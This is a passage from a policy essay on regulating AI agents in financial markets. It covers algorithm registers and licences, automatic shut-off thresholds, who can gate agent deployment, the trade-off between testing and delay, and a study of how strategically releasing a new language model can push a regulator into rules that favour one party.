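A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* and pointed to the simulations, the survey and work on AI scenarios. This work may give earlier warning, but so far none of it sets a limit on agents or specifies a result that would allow firms to give them more freedom.

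### Registers, licences and automatic shut-offs

A regulator can only check agents it knows about. Chiodo and Müller propose a public register that would start with the largest and riskiest algorithms and describe what each does, who controls it and where it operates. They concede that registering every algorithm is impossible and that many companies would object to revealing trade secrets. The proposal would also require developers or the firms that deploy algorithms to hold a licence, which they could lose after causing harm.

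Their case for starting small is mathematical. With N programs, the number of pairs that could interact is:

pairs = N × (N − 1) / 2

A group of 100 programs contains 4,950 pairs. If a register made ten of the programs visible, the number of pairs in which both programs are hidden would fall by 19%, to 4,005. Chiodo and Müller use the same reasoning to argue that dealing with 70% of systems would deal with 91% of their collisions.

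The calculation assumes that every pair is equally risky and that dealing with one program makes all its interactions safe. Starting with the largest programs could reduce risk by more than 19% if they cause most of the harm. But listing a program doesn't change how it behaves, so the register would reduce harm only if somebody used it to change or stop dangerous programs.

They also want programs to shut off automatically when their activity changes suddenly, because people may react too slowly. Their suggested limit for Knight Capital, $1 million of trades a minute, shows how hard it can be to choose a threshold. Knight handled about a tenth of the well over $100 billion of US shares traded each day, so its normal business of more than $25 million a minute would have triggered the shut-off almost immediately. A limit on unexplained holdings, or on the number of trades for each customer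 order, would have been more useful.

### Who can close the gate?

The obvious objection to staged deployment is that no single body controls entry to the open web. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report prepared for the Australian government, distinguish three settings by who can impose rules:

| Setting | Who governs the agents | Example |
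|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls all of them | A bank's internal agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules | An exchange |
| Open environments | No central authority | Agents dealing with strangers across the web |

In the first setting, a firm can pause everything on its own. In the second, it needs the others to agree or an operator to act. In an open environment, a firm can control its own agent but not the agents it meets. Retailers that block shopping agents have the same problem, because each controls only its own site.

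Regulators can put checks where agents need something from an institution. An agent that buys shares needs a broker, and one that pays for goods usually needs a bank or card network. These firms could limit a new agent to small payments and raise the limit once it has a good record. Such checks would do little about an agent that only posts comments, since posting doesn't require a payment.

A more ambitious approach would give agents a market of their own. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) distinguish "sandbox economies" by how easily they affect the human economy, and expect one to emerge by itself with few barriers between the two. An operator could instead start with strong barriers and relax them in steps. But trading among agents alone can't show how people will respond, so much of the risk would remain until the barriers were lowered.

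### The cost of waiting

Delay also does harm when an agent turns out to be useful. Trading became cheaper after the New York Stock Exchange automated its quotes, so a slower introduction would have kept costs higher for the stocks that were automated last. Long approval processes can also protect established firms, which can wait more easily than new ones.

Suppose an agent would save customers $1 million a month but has a 5% chance of causing a crash that costs $200 million. The expected loss from a crash is $10 million. If six months of testing would detect half of all dangerous agents, it would avoid $5 million of expected losses but cost $6 million in missed savings. If it would detect 80% of them, it would avoid $8 million of expected losses, which is more than the missed savings.

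The case for delay depends on what the test can detect. A saturation design, which can detect market-wide effects, may justify a longer wait than an ordinary small trial. A staged introduction can also preserve some of the savings during testing by letting some customers use the agent under limits.

### When a new model changes the rules without being used

Gradual release can also allow manipulation. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies a game in which two participants, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain, trade or persuade on their behalf. A regulator sets the rules, such as whether the models can exchange free-form messages and how many rounds they have. It aims for either a fair or an efficient outcome, and predicts which models Alice and Bob will choose under each set of rules.

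In the main example, the regulator wants fairness, and four models are available. Alice then releases a fifth, E:

| Situation | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules, before E | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Original rules, E available | 0.976 | Not reported | Not reported |
| New rules, E available | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Under the original rules, Alice would use E and the outcome would become less fair. The regulator therefore switches to the fairest rules now available. Under those rules nobody uses E, but Alice earns more than before and Bob earns less. Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect.

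Waiting to see whether anyone uses E would not solve the problem. The regulator would change the rules after seeing Alice adopt E, and E would then fall out of use. If the regulator restored the original rules because E was no longer used, Alice would start using it again.

To find out how often this happens, the study used existing records of 80,100 games between 13 language models. In more than 50,000 comparisons, it calculated what would happen as models became available. Many releases helped one participant and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and neither participant used the new model. After 43% to 53% of all releases, the old rules were no longer the best for the regulator's goal.

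Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common:

| Game and regulator's goal | No bans | Up to one ban |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, fairness | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Negotiation, fairness | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Persuasion, efficiency | 18.3% | 35.7% |

These are shares of the releases that helped one participant and hurt the other. A regulator that can ban only one model may have used its ban before the new model arrives. It then can't ban the new one without readmitting the old one, so it may need different rules. The effect eventually became less common as the number of bans increased.

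Shapira and colleagues present this as evidence of a vulnerability, not proof that anyone has exploited it. The regulator in their study knows how every pair of models would perform under every set of rules, which no real regulator does. Real markets also have more than two participants, and the 50,000 comparisons don't involve developers choosing when to release a model. A real firm would need to predict the regulator's response well enough to profit from it.

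A regulator could prevent the manipulation by promising not to change the rules, but it would then often be stuck with rules that no longer suited its goal. In the example, fairness would be only slightly lower, at 0.976 instead of 0.990.

A better defence is to keep every new model out until it has passed a test. The regulator could then always keep the old rules and models, and in the example fairness would stay at 1.00. It would admit a new model only if some combination of rules and models did better. Bob could still lose under such a combination, but a model's release alone could not force the regulator to accept a worse one. The study's results on bans are therefore a reason to be wary of partial restrictions, but not of excluding new models by default. An exchange or a broker can exclude models this way, but on an open platform anyone can start using a new model on the day of its release.
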